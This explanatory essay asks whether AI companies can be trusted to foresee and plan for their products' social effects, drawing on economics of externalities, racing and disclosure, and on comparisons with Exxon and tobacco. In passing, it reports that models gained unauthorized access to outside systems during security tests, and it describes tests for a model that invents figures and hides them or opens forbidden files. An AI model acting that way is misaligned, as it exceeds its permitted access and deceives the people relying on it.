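# Can AI companies be trusted to foresee and plan for the social consequences of their own products?

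## What is an AI company expected to foresee, and what does it stand to gain?

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. These companies also test their models for dangers, study how people use them, forecast their effects on jobs and security, and propose laws to deal with the results. Much of the public evidence about the effects of AI therefore comes from the firms that sell it. Customers can find out for themselves whether a product works, so the question of whether outsiders should trust this evidence is about societal consequences, meaning effects on people and institutions other than the buyer.

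Suppose a developer has built a model that can do much of the work of junior office staff, such as reading contracts, checking figures and drafting memos for a senior colleague to correct. In the agenda of its in-house research group, the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic (2026) notes that many professions use junior roles such as paralegal or junior analyst to train their future seniors, and asks how anyone will become an expert if AI absorbs the tasks that used to build expertise. Somebody has to decide whether the model is safe to release, how it will affect the people who now hold those jobs, and what to do for them. The developer will have opinions on all of these questions and a large financial stake in the answers.

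### The money, as of late 2026

Anthropic does most of its business with companies and is strong in coding tools. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times that of the same period in 2025, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Of its $80.7 billion net loss for that half-year, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that convert into shares. The operating loss was $693 million, and operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash. Third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, up about 47% from the previous quarter, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

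Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, selling 980 million at $83 each in the largest initial public offering ever. The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Amazon and Google, two of its largest shareholders, are also its suppliers and rivals. Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. Neither stake carries a vote. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a single special share, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before the sale.

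Amazon and Google rent chips to Anthropic and resell Claude for a fee while selling competing models. Their cloud marketplaces and Microsoft's brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus, Lichtenberg reports, that these relationships create conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Google profits from sales of Claude as well as Gemini, so it would not be a disinterested judge of the effects of Anthropic's products.

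Anthropic must also pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts its total computing commitments at $750 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), puts them at roughly $800 billion, against the $131 billion the company had on hand before the share sale. At the third quarter's rate of sales, $750 billion is about eleven years of revenue. This spending plan works only if customers buy far more AI than they do now.

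OpenAI is under more financial pressure. It earns money from subscriptions, business customers and, since February, advertisements in ChatGPT. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, recalls that chief executive Sam Altman had once called advertising a last resort. Third-quarter revenue reached $10 billion, nearly three times that of a year earlier, though The Straits Times cautions that OpenAI and Anthropic have counted revenue differently. The operating loss for the quarter was $13.5 billion. By the end of November, annualized revenue, a projection from recent sales, was $50 billion, flat over two months and a fifth below what the company had hoped for, according to press reports collected by Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Those reports also describe trouble closing a $20 billion funding round that values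 OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. Investors have so far completed an $11 billion part of the round. OpenAI filed confidentially for its own share sale in June, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*, but has since postponed the listing until 2027.

Google DeepMind does not have to raise money this way because Google's other businesses can pay for it, but it competes for many of the same corporate buyers.

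The developer of the office model has a financial stake in its own forecast about junior staff. A grim forecast may lead lawmakers to tax or delay the product, while a mild one lets sales continue. The developer therefore has a conflict of interest, because it must judge a matter in which it gains or loses by the verdict. This implies nothing about its character, since a judge who owns shares in one of the litigants has a conflict of interest even if she rules fairly.

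An externality is an effect, good or bad, that an activity has on people other than those who decide on it. A law firm that buys the office model saves on wages, and the developer collects a fee. The graduate who finds no first job had no part in either decision, and neither did the clients who will find experienced lawyers scarce in fifteen years. There would be a good externality too if cheap contract review put legal help within reach of people who could never afford it. In the opinion piece *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026) observes that the prospectus treats job displacement and rogue agents as risks to Anthropic but doesn't count the harm its products might do to everyone else. That omission isn't improper, since a prospectus exists to inform investors. But Chakravorti wants the company to file a second document for the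 rest of the public, and no such document exists yet.

### Testing, forecasting and planning

Assessing the impact of a company's model involves three jobs that call for different evidence, though people tend to speak of them as one.

Testing for dangerous behaviour means finding out what a model can and will do under conditions the tester controls. Staff give it tasks and score the results, largely before release. With the office model, they would check whether it invents a figure and then conceals the invention, opens files it has no permission to open, or helps a user break into a client's network. A company's own study of these questions is a self-assessment, which developers publish mainly in two forms. A system card comes out with a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A risk report comes out periodically and explains how dangerous the company judges its current models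 to be and why. Both are based on a safety framework, the published policy in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards.

An external assessment is a study of the same matters by people outside the developer, whoever pays for it. Such an assessment can be less independent than the word "external" suggests. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews their models, including the evaluators who work inside the company.

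Forecasting is a different sort of inquiry because it studies the economy, of which the model is only one part. Forecasting the effects of the office model means estimating how many firms will buy it, and whether they will use it to take on more work with the same people or to do the same work with fewer. Cheaper contract review might raise the demand for contract review, or a rival might release something better. Testing the model can't settle these questions. Anthropic publishes an Economic Index that tracks how people use Claude. An index of that kind could show law firms handing over their document review, but not whether they then cancelled next year's intake of trainees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges this gap in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on what governments should do about AI. He says governments have types of data that his company does not,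 and he wants them to expand their statistics to track displacement. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that the effects of a technology are often hard to anticipate until it is too late to manage them easily.

Planning a response depends partly on evidence and partly on deciding who should pay. Amodei lists wage insurance for people who have to take a lower-paying job, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, training grants and, if the demand for labour falls permanently, long-term income support. He suggests that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could finance that support. His own firm would presumably be among the relevant companies, which makes the proposal more creditable but also shows why a developer cannot set the rate. A developer can plan some things itself, such as when to release the office model and at what price. The Anthropic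 Institute goes further and asks whether AI companies, in partnership with government, might turn "dials" that slow the spread of AI in particular sectors, much as central banks adjust interest rates. Central banks do this under a legal mandate, which AI companies don't have.

These tasks should be kept separate because a company that does one well tends to get credit for the others. A careful system card for the office model is good evidence about how the model behaves but no evidence about graduate hiring. The law that Amodei proposes has the same limit. It would require qualified third parties to test models above a certain size for cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers, and it would let the government block a release on those grounds only. The office model could pass every test without anyone asking how it would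 affect paralegals. Amodei addresses that effect later in the essay, under economic policy, where he proposes measurement and money but no power to stop a release.

### Does the company know, say and act?

"Trust" can also mean different things. An outsider deciding whether to trust the maker of the office model may want to know whether the company knows what the model will do, whether it discloses what it knows, or whether it acts on that knowledge.

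Six months after release, an AI company might see in its usage records that customers now hand over whole assignments, where they used to ask for help with parts. The company would have a good idea of which tasks the model has taken over, but would know little about what happened to the people who used to do them. If it reported only what it could see, it could mislead people even while being honest.

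A company that foresees a harm may not disclose it. Mills reports that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. Nolan reports that it also disclosed that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. Disclosing such unflattering facts counts in Anthropic's favour, but US securities law punishes companies that hide material risks from investors, and a trainee analyst has no comparable claim to a frank account of her career prospects. Candour also carries legal risk. Chakravorti points out that Anthropic warns in the same filing that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

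A company can also foresee a risk, disclose it, and carry on. Anthropic told investors that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its ability to develop and put in place the matching safety measures. This frank admission leaves open what the company would do if that happened. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly". The developer of the office model would face that test if its own research suggested a slower release while a competitor was a few weeks behind.

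The answers can differ by task, so there might be good reason to trust a company's security tests but doubt its employment forecasts. If a company doesn't know what effects its products will have, the remedy is better data. If it knows but doesn't say, the remedy is a duty to disclose. A company that discloses the effects and still does nothing will probably act only if a binding rule requires it to. More transparency, the most common demand in this field, directly addresses the failure to disclose but only indirectly helps with the other two problems.

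### Two theses

The case against the developers is that they are poor judges of their own effects, because they gain from some answers and lose from others, much of the harm falls on strangers, and they help choose how the effects are measured. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests, but outside experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Developers can be poor judges without lying. Kreps describes a Silicon Valley bubble of people who "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity", and sincere people may be harder to correct than cynics. A long list of warnings doesn't refute the case either. Mills calls the prospectus unusually candid, whereas Mowshowitz, after a close reading, thinks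 it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal business. If he is right, the emphasis changes with the audience, since Amodei's essay for policymakers describes the same risks as undeniable.

The opposing thesis is that nobody but the developer knows enough. A developer sees what the office model can do before anyone outside does, and afterwards it holds the records of how customers use it. It can also watch its own workplace, and Anthropic says that software engineering there is already changing radically. Amodei argues that developers saw where the technology was heading, while people who judged it by its current abilities took it for something like the latest consumer app. He adds that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that Congress can take several years to act on a technology that changes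 in months. An impartial body without access would be studying last year's model. This argument is serious, and it is strongest for testing. The Anthropic Institute takes it too far when it reasons that, because safety research needs close contact with frontier systems, research on the economy and society needs it by "the same logic". Close contact with the office model reveals what it can do to a contract, but rather little about what a law firm will do with its trainees. Some of the developers' advantage also consists of data they could share, and the Institute promises to share more of it so that outsiders can work on the same questions. The strength of the thesis depends on how much of a developer's knowledge could be shared, and how soon.

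## How can profit, competition and reputation distort a company's judgment?

In the simplest case, a company measures a harm accurately and still responds to it badly.

### The company's share of the harm

Suppose the developer of the office model could spend $50 million on a precaution that would prevent $400 million of harm. For society this is a bargain. But suppose the company would bear only 10% of the harm itself, through lawsuits, refunds and lost customers. The precaution then saves it $40 million and costs it $50 million, and a company that cares only about profit will skip it. Such a company takes a precaution only if

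c < s × H

where c is the cost of the precaution, H is the expected harm it prevents and s is the share of that harm the company bears. Society would want every precaution that costs less than H. In the example the company would change its mind once its share rose above 12.5%. A better forecast would make no difference, because it already knew the figure was $400 million.

Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, calls this externality the core policy problem of frontier AI. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a formal model of companies that deploy AI agents, the share of the harm that a company bears falls towards zero if liability is weak or if the harm is diffuse and slow to appear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds another case, harms that are hard to trace to their source.

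A company's share s can differ greatly from one harm to another. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews the economics of accidents and finds that markets discipline companies much better for harm to customers than for harm to third parties. Trout works for a firm that insures AI risks, so he has a stake in the subject. If the office model puts an invented figure into a contract, the law firm will complain and may cancel. The graduate who can't find a first job was never a customer, so s for that harm is close to zero.

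Even where customers do complain, the developer of the underlying model may do too little. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one supplier of an AI model and several competing businesses that build on it, and considers only lesser harms such as toxic output or unqualified advice. Competition leads the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit, since a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. The supplier may spend too little, because its access fees recover only part of the value its safety work creates for others. Making the supplier liable for accidents does little to change these results. A frontier developer that sells its model to other businesses is in the supplier's position.

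Bankruptcy limits the share of a disaster's damages that a company can pay. A company with $200 billion in assets can't pay more than 20% of the damages from a $1 trillion disaster, whatever a court orders. Beyond that point, according to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets. Trout asked which developers could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. He concluded that Google and Microsoft easily could, that most start-ups could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on their investors' willingness to keep backing them. His figures date from 2025. Anthropic has far more money on hand now, so the limit matters to it only for much larger disasters, which ordinary insurance policies cap or exclude.

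The inequality also applies to research. A study of how the office model affects trainee hiring is a kind of precaution, because it costs money and is useful if somebody acts on the results to prevent harm. A company that bears almost none of that harm has almost no financial reason to run the study, so it may fail to learn about the harm as well as fail to prevent it.

### Racing

Competition makes precautions more expensive, because most of them take time and a company can lose sales to competitors during a delay. Anthropic's third-quarter sales were about $1.3 billion a week. A delay that lost it 4% of one week's sales would cost about $50 million, as much as the precaution in the example.

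Rivals also react to one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a mathematical paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the best-known account of how they do so. In its model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI works is equal to the team's safety level, and if the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

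A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's skill, including their own. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and the difference in value to it between winning and losing is e times the safety level. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when the safety level is µ/(en), and at that point no team gains by changing its choice alone. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. It rises with the number of teams (n) and their enmity (e), and falls as skill matters more relative to corner-cutting (µ).

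Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own skill only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

The risk rises when teams know their own or their rivals' skill, because a team that knows it is weak will skimp on safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will do the same to stay ahead. Halving e, the enmity between teams, lowers the risk from 60% to 20%. Adding teams generally raises the risk, but it can lower it if teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that skimped on safety.

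Several of these assumptions fit today's developers badly. In the model there is one race with one prize, but OpenAI and Anthropic both earn billions from a succession of products, and neither goes out of business if the other releases first. Safety work in the model only slows a team down, but an AI system that follows instructions and doesn't invent figures is also easier to sell. A disaster in the model hurts every team, which is plausible for an AI that escapes control but wrong for job losses, since a developer that wins the market for contract review suffers no disaster when paralegals are laid off.

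Armstrong and colleagues' most important assumption is that teams choose once and cannot respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds that knowledge, both firms face some risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, only restraint is stable, and in between, either can persist. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal progress for a while, because each can build a lead before the other reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that information had the opposite effect. The newer model seems the better guide for companies that compete again with every release, but the older result still applies to a final sprint in which nobody expects another round.

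Having many competitors can also keep a race going. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Above a critical number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to harm it more than help it, because a rival's disaster would hit it even if it stayed out.

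AI companies hurry partly because they are in a contest and partly because each ignores the risk it imposes on others. Gan (2026) separates these causes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's scenario, three racing developers take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule set to maximise the developers' joint payoff would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. The contest accounts for 65% of that difference, averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed, or 44% if the starting risk is 25%.

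Gan set the strength of the competition to make the developers race at the assumed speed, so these numbers estimate the losses from such a race but are not evidence that one is under way. The qualitative results are more useful. One developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule because its rivals only partly match its slowdown. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, and in the model it does not slow any developer down.

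Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition may lead firms to release too early in order to be first to market, but may also lead them to delay so they can learn from a rival's mistakes.

There is little direct evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants played in pairs. In each round, a player chose either a safe move, which advanced them one step, or an unsafe move, which advanced them one and a half steps and earned them more money. Unsafe moves raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

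The researchers had predicted that players facing 90% would be more careful than players facing 60%, and that cautious people would play more safely, but neither prediction held. When they looked at the data again, they found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also took more risks, although that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. These findings are at best weak evidence about how companies make decisions, because they came after the planned tests had failed and the players were risking only their own winnings. Still, they suggest that a developer's caution may depend more on how it sees its rival than on how it sees the danger.

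### What silence gives away

A company that has found bad news must then decide whether to tell anyone. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why keeping quiet should not work. Suppose everybody knows that the developer of the office model has finished a study of junior hiring at its customers, and that anything it publishes must be true. The result is a score from 0, the worst anyone feared, to 1, no harm, and every score is equally likely.

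If outsiders infer nothing from a company's silence, they will guess that its score is 0.5, so a company with a higher score will publish. Outsiders who realize this will take silence to mean a score below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. Any company above 0.25 will then publish too. The argument repeats until only a company with the worst possible score has no reason to publish.

Real companies withhold a lot of information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why managers withhold forecasts that would move the share price without affecting the business. One of his answers was that outsiders often can't tell whether a manager knows anything. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this point in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, arguing that because silence may mean either ignorance or bad news, managers disclose only some of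 their news.

Let p be the probability that the developer has a finding at all. It publishes good findings and withholds those below some threshold t. The silent companies are then a mixture. Some have no study, and their average is 0.5. Others are hiding a score somewhere between 0 and t, and their average is t/2. A company gains by publishing only if its finding beats the score that outsiders give to silence, so t has to equal the average of the mixture:

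t = [(1 − p) × 0.5 + p × t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

The solution is t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p. For p = 0.5, t is about 0.41, so the company withholds the worst 41% of possible findings, and a company that has found 0.05 is treated as if it had found 0.41. For p = 0.9, t falls to about 0.24. As p approaches 1, t approaches 0 and the company discloses almost all bad findings, as Grossman and Milgrom predicted.

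In the model, about 29% of silent companies are hiding something when p is 0.5, and about 68% are when p is 0.9. Silence is therefore fairly strong evidence against a company that has obviously had the data and staff to look, but weak evidence against a small start-up.

A law can therefore achieve much of its effect by requiring the study. If every developer above a certain size must examine junior hiring among its customers, and everyone knows it has done so, p is 1 and a silent company can't claim that it never looked. It could still claim this if the law only required companies to publish what they found. The law would also have to fix the question and the method in advance. The model has a single score, but a real research team can analyse the same records in ten ways and publish only the three most flattering results, without saying anything false.

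In the model, a company would always want to investigate in secret, since it could withhold any findings it disliked. Lawyers may advise against this, because a withheld finding can be used in court as proof that the company knew. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, points to evidence from cyber insurance that companies bury the results of their own investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. So while liability raises the share of the harm that a company bears, it may also discourage the company from investigating or from sharing what it learns.

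### Sincere mistakes

People can also misjudge the evidence without hiding any of it. Psychologists use the term motivated reasoning for the tendency to accept a welcome conclusion easily and to hunt for flaws in an unwelcome one.

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer, shows how easily self-interest can bias people's predictions. In their experiment, pairs of participants read the same file on a road accident case and bargained over the damages, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. They also predicted what a judge would award. Although they earned a bonus for getting close, those playing the plaintiff predicted higher awards than those playing the defendant. When participants learned their roles before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with only 6% when they learned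 them afterwards.

The timing suggests that people became biased while they were reading. Staff who interpret a developer's test results have known for years which side they are on, and many own shares. But they also have professional training and colleagues who argue back, which the participants lacked, so we can't infer from the experiment how large the effect is inside an AI company. The experiment does support deciding what would count as a bad result before anyone sees the data, or giving the data to people with no stake in the result.

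A company's interests can affect which questions its people ask as well as how they answer them. *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money* (O'Reilly, 2024) argues that most risks of a new technology are hard to predict, but that risks arising from the way a company makes money are not. O'Reilly gives the example of Amazon, whose search results once put the best products first. He and his colleagues found that the most-clicked sponsored products were on average 17% more expensive than the alternatives and 33% lower in Amazon's own ranking. Amazon disputes several of the conclusions and says that the data were limited. If O'Reilly is right, outsiders can foresee some of a model's effects without having access to it. For example, OpenAI now sells advertising in ChatGPT, so an outsider could ask whether advertisers will influence the answers. Testing the model's capabilities would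 not settle that question, and a company that thinks of risk mainly as dangerous capability may never ask it.

A company's judgment also depends on who works there. Trout lists overconfidence and the winner's curse among the industry's problems. Suppose twenty groups of founders each estimate how dangerous a product would be, and their errors are random. The groups that underestimate the danger are the most likely to go ahead, so the people running the industry will be too optimistic on average, even though nobody reasoned badly.

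Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, makes a similar point about researchers, who have mostly benefited from technology. She cites a 2022 analysis of 100 prominent AI papers, only 2% of which mentioned any potential for harm. She also cites strong correlations, across various industries, between industry funding and conclusions that suit the industry. Selection may explain part of those correlations, since a company doesn't need to pressure anyone if it funds scientists who already agree with it.

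The 2022 figure is a poor guide to frontier developers today, who write about danger at length. Their staff may be selected for a different belief, since many people presumably join because they expect AI to become extremely powerful soon. They may well be right, but a staff selected this way will tend to forecast large effects of every kind, including harmful ones.

### Too mild or too alarming

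A company's forecasts can therefore overstate harm as well as understate it. Tobacco and oil companies are the standard examples of playing down harm, which makes sense for a company that wants to avoid regulation. But an AI company also has investors as an audience, and they pay for powerful technology. They would see a finding that the office model replaces hardly any junior staff as bad news, and a company courting them would withhold it and publish the frightening finding that the model replaces many.

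Raising alarm may also help companies with lawmakers. Hiscott describes a cynical reading in which industry leaders overstate the danger to look like the only people able to handle it, and so gain more control over their own oversight. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, makes this charge against Amodei, arguing that stricter regulation would entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. Economists call it regulatory capture when a dominant company shapes the rules for its own benefit.

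Amodei replies that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies down and favour smaller ones, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). He points out that many of the regulations it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue. This is a fair reply about start-ups, but it doesn't answer the charge about large rivals. The same rule might cost them more because they have invested less in the testing it demands.

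A company may also want rules because it is stuck in a race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model leads to this result. In a summary from the university where two of them work (UChicago Harris, 2026), Bueno de Mesquita says that calls for industry-wide rules need not be purely public-spirited. Common limits would relieve each firm of the pressure to give up safety for speed. A company in that position could sincerely warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions on the next model.

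Readers can't infer much about a company's motives from its warnings or its calls for regulation. They can learn more by asking who would pay for a proposed rule and whether the company tells investors the same thing it tells legislators. Bias in the company's forecasts is hard to correct for because its direction is uncertain. If developers always understated job losses by a third, readers could adjust the figure. But an estimate of large losses may be too high because the company wants to impress investors, or too low because it wants to avoid worrying legislators, and readers need data from outside the company to tell which.

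### What pushes the other way

Companies also have selfish reasons to be careful. These reasons raise s in the inequality, and some are much stronger than others.

Liability is the most direct check. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and that five complaints from private plaintiffs came in around the same time. Many of the states' claims resemble those that Meta settled in August. Such lawsuits can make a company pay for harm it would otherwise ignore, but only if a plaintiff has a legal claim and some way to trace the injury to the product.

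Losing customers' trust puts pressure on a company faster than courts do, provided that customers can see the problem. Trout's review finds that firms tend to take less care when buyers can observe less about safety, and that a good reputation protects buyers less well as competition increases. Someone will eventually notice if the office model invents a figure in a contract, but a slight bias towards whichever side drafted the document might go unnoticed for years.

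Companies also share a reputation, which weakens each one's incentive to protect it. Trout compares a major AI accident to Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident that set back the whole American nuclear industry. Such an accident would hurt every AI developer, but a company deciding whether to take a precaution counts only its own share of the loss.

Staff have power over AI companies because California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. The clearest example so far came in 2023, when more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had removed. A company that depends on researchers who care about safety has a reason to take safety seriously, but those researchers may also hold shares that lose value when a release is late.

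A company with a long and profitable future should be more cautious, because it has more to lose. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is easier to sustain when firms put more weight on later profits. This effect weakens when money is short. OpenAI has flat revenue and an unfinished funding round, so the next few quarters must weigh heavily in its decisions, whatever its leaders believe about the long term. The prospect of later profits also gives a company reason to prevent only the disasters that would hurt it.

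These pressures are strong enough when the harm comes soon, the victim can trace it and either sue or stop paying, and the company can afford the resulting losses. The office model's invented figures meet these conditions reasonably well. If the model broke into a client's network, the conditions would be only partly met, because the client would sue but might take months to discover what had happened. The loss of junior jobs meets almost none of them. A graduate whom no law firm hires has no subscription to cancel and no legal claim to bring, and she will probably never learn which company's model did the work she would have done.

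## What happened when other industries judged their own products?

Most of the people harmed by global warming never dealt with the companies that sold the oil, just as a graduate who can't find a first job because AI does the office work may never have dealt with the AI's developer. Exxon had little financial reason to study that harm, but it began doing so in the late 1970s. Enough of its papers are now public for outsiders to check its forecasts against what happened.

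### Exxon's forecasts and its advertisements

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists. Twelve of these, dating from 1977 to 2003, contained 16 projections of global temperature. The scientists made 12 of the projections with models they built or ran themselves, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from outside research. Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019 at the latest. They counted it as accurate if projected and observed warming differed by no more than the margin of error.

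On the simplest comparison, ten of Exxon's 16 projections were accurate, two forecast too much warming and four too little. Other reasonable ways of counting put the accurate share at 75% to 83%. Exxon's projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, and 18 academic and government projections from the same era averaged 0.19°C. On a skill score where 100% is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming no warming, Exxon's projections averaged 67% and the academic and government ones 69%.

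Exxon therefore knew as much as anyone, but in public it followed a strategy, set out in a 1988 internal memo, to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". Its scientists had predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years, and the UN's climate panel announced in 1995 that it had detected it. In 2004 the company still said that uncertainty limited its ability to determine the human role. In 2015 its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the climate at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from the climate at 450, although the company's own 1982 projection implied a difference of 1.3°C.

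Supran and Oreskes have both given expert input to lawsuits over climate damage and supported campaigns to sell off fossil fuel shares, so they are not neutral. The Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the study, according to its catalogue entry. But anyone can repeat the comparison, because the projections and temperature records are public.

Five of the 12 documents were peer-reviewed papers, so Exxon did not keep its science secret. Readers of its scientists' journal articles would have been well informed, unlike readers of its advertisements. The same could be true of an AI company, whose system cards, lobbying and speeches come from different people with different audiences. But independent scientists could contradict Exxon because they knew just as much about the climate, whereas nobody outside the office model's developer has the model's usage records.

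### Research bodies that served the tobacco companies

Cigarette makers funded research to keep open the question of whether smoking was harmful. Studies had linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939 and again in 1950. In 1954 the chief executives of the biggest American tobacco companies and the public relations executive John W. Hill founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that Hill persuaded the executives to support science rather than shun it, because they could then fund sceptics and create controversy among scientists. Internal documents that later emerged through whistleblowers and lawsuits show that the industry knew smoking was dangerous and nicotine addictive, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*,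 an analysis of the industry's presence at scientific events.

Such a body can mislead without falsifying anything. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* describes how Philip Morris, in the 1990s, collected studies that linked children's breathing problems to damp homes, infections, heredity and gas cookers, but not to tobacco smoke. The Center for Indoor Air Research, another industry body, then funded research that played down the effect of smoke on people in inner-city housing. Damp and infections do cause breathing problems, so a study of them may be sound and still help to sell cigarettes. Similarly, an AI developer could pay for excellent research on how its model for office work helps small law firms, but for none on what happens to trainees.

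The 1998 settlement between the companies and the US states dissolved the Council, the Center and a third body, the Tobacco Institute. A 2006 court ruling banned the companies from recreating them in another form.

The National Cancer Institute had meanwhile invited tobacco companies to join the group planning its research on a less hazardous cigarette. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, it did so because it thought the companies had expertise it lacked, would have to make any new product, and wanted safer cigarettes. The first two are also good reasons to consult AI developers. But the institute had no way to check the companies' motives, because the evidence was in files it couldn't see.

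S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Hiscott, who quotes him, worries that AI research depends on industry in a similar way. She cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty, and 97% of those working on ethics, had at some point worked for big technology companies or taken their money. Such ties make it harder to find an expert with no stake in the answer, though they don't prove bias, since these companies employ many of the people who know the subject.

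### Drug trials

Exxon and the tobacco companies are individual defendants whose files came out because people had reason to suspect them, so research on drug trials gives a better idea of how company funding affects research in ordinary cases. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) pooled 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

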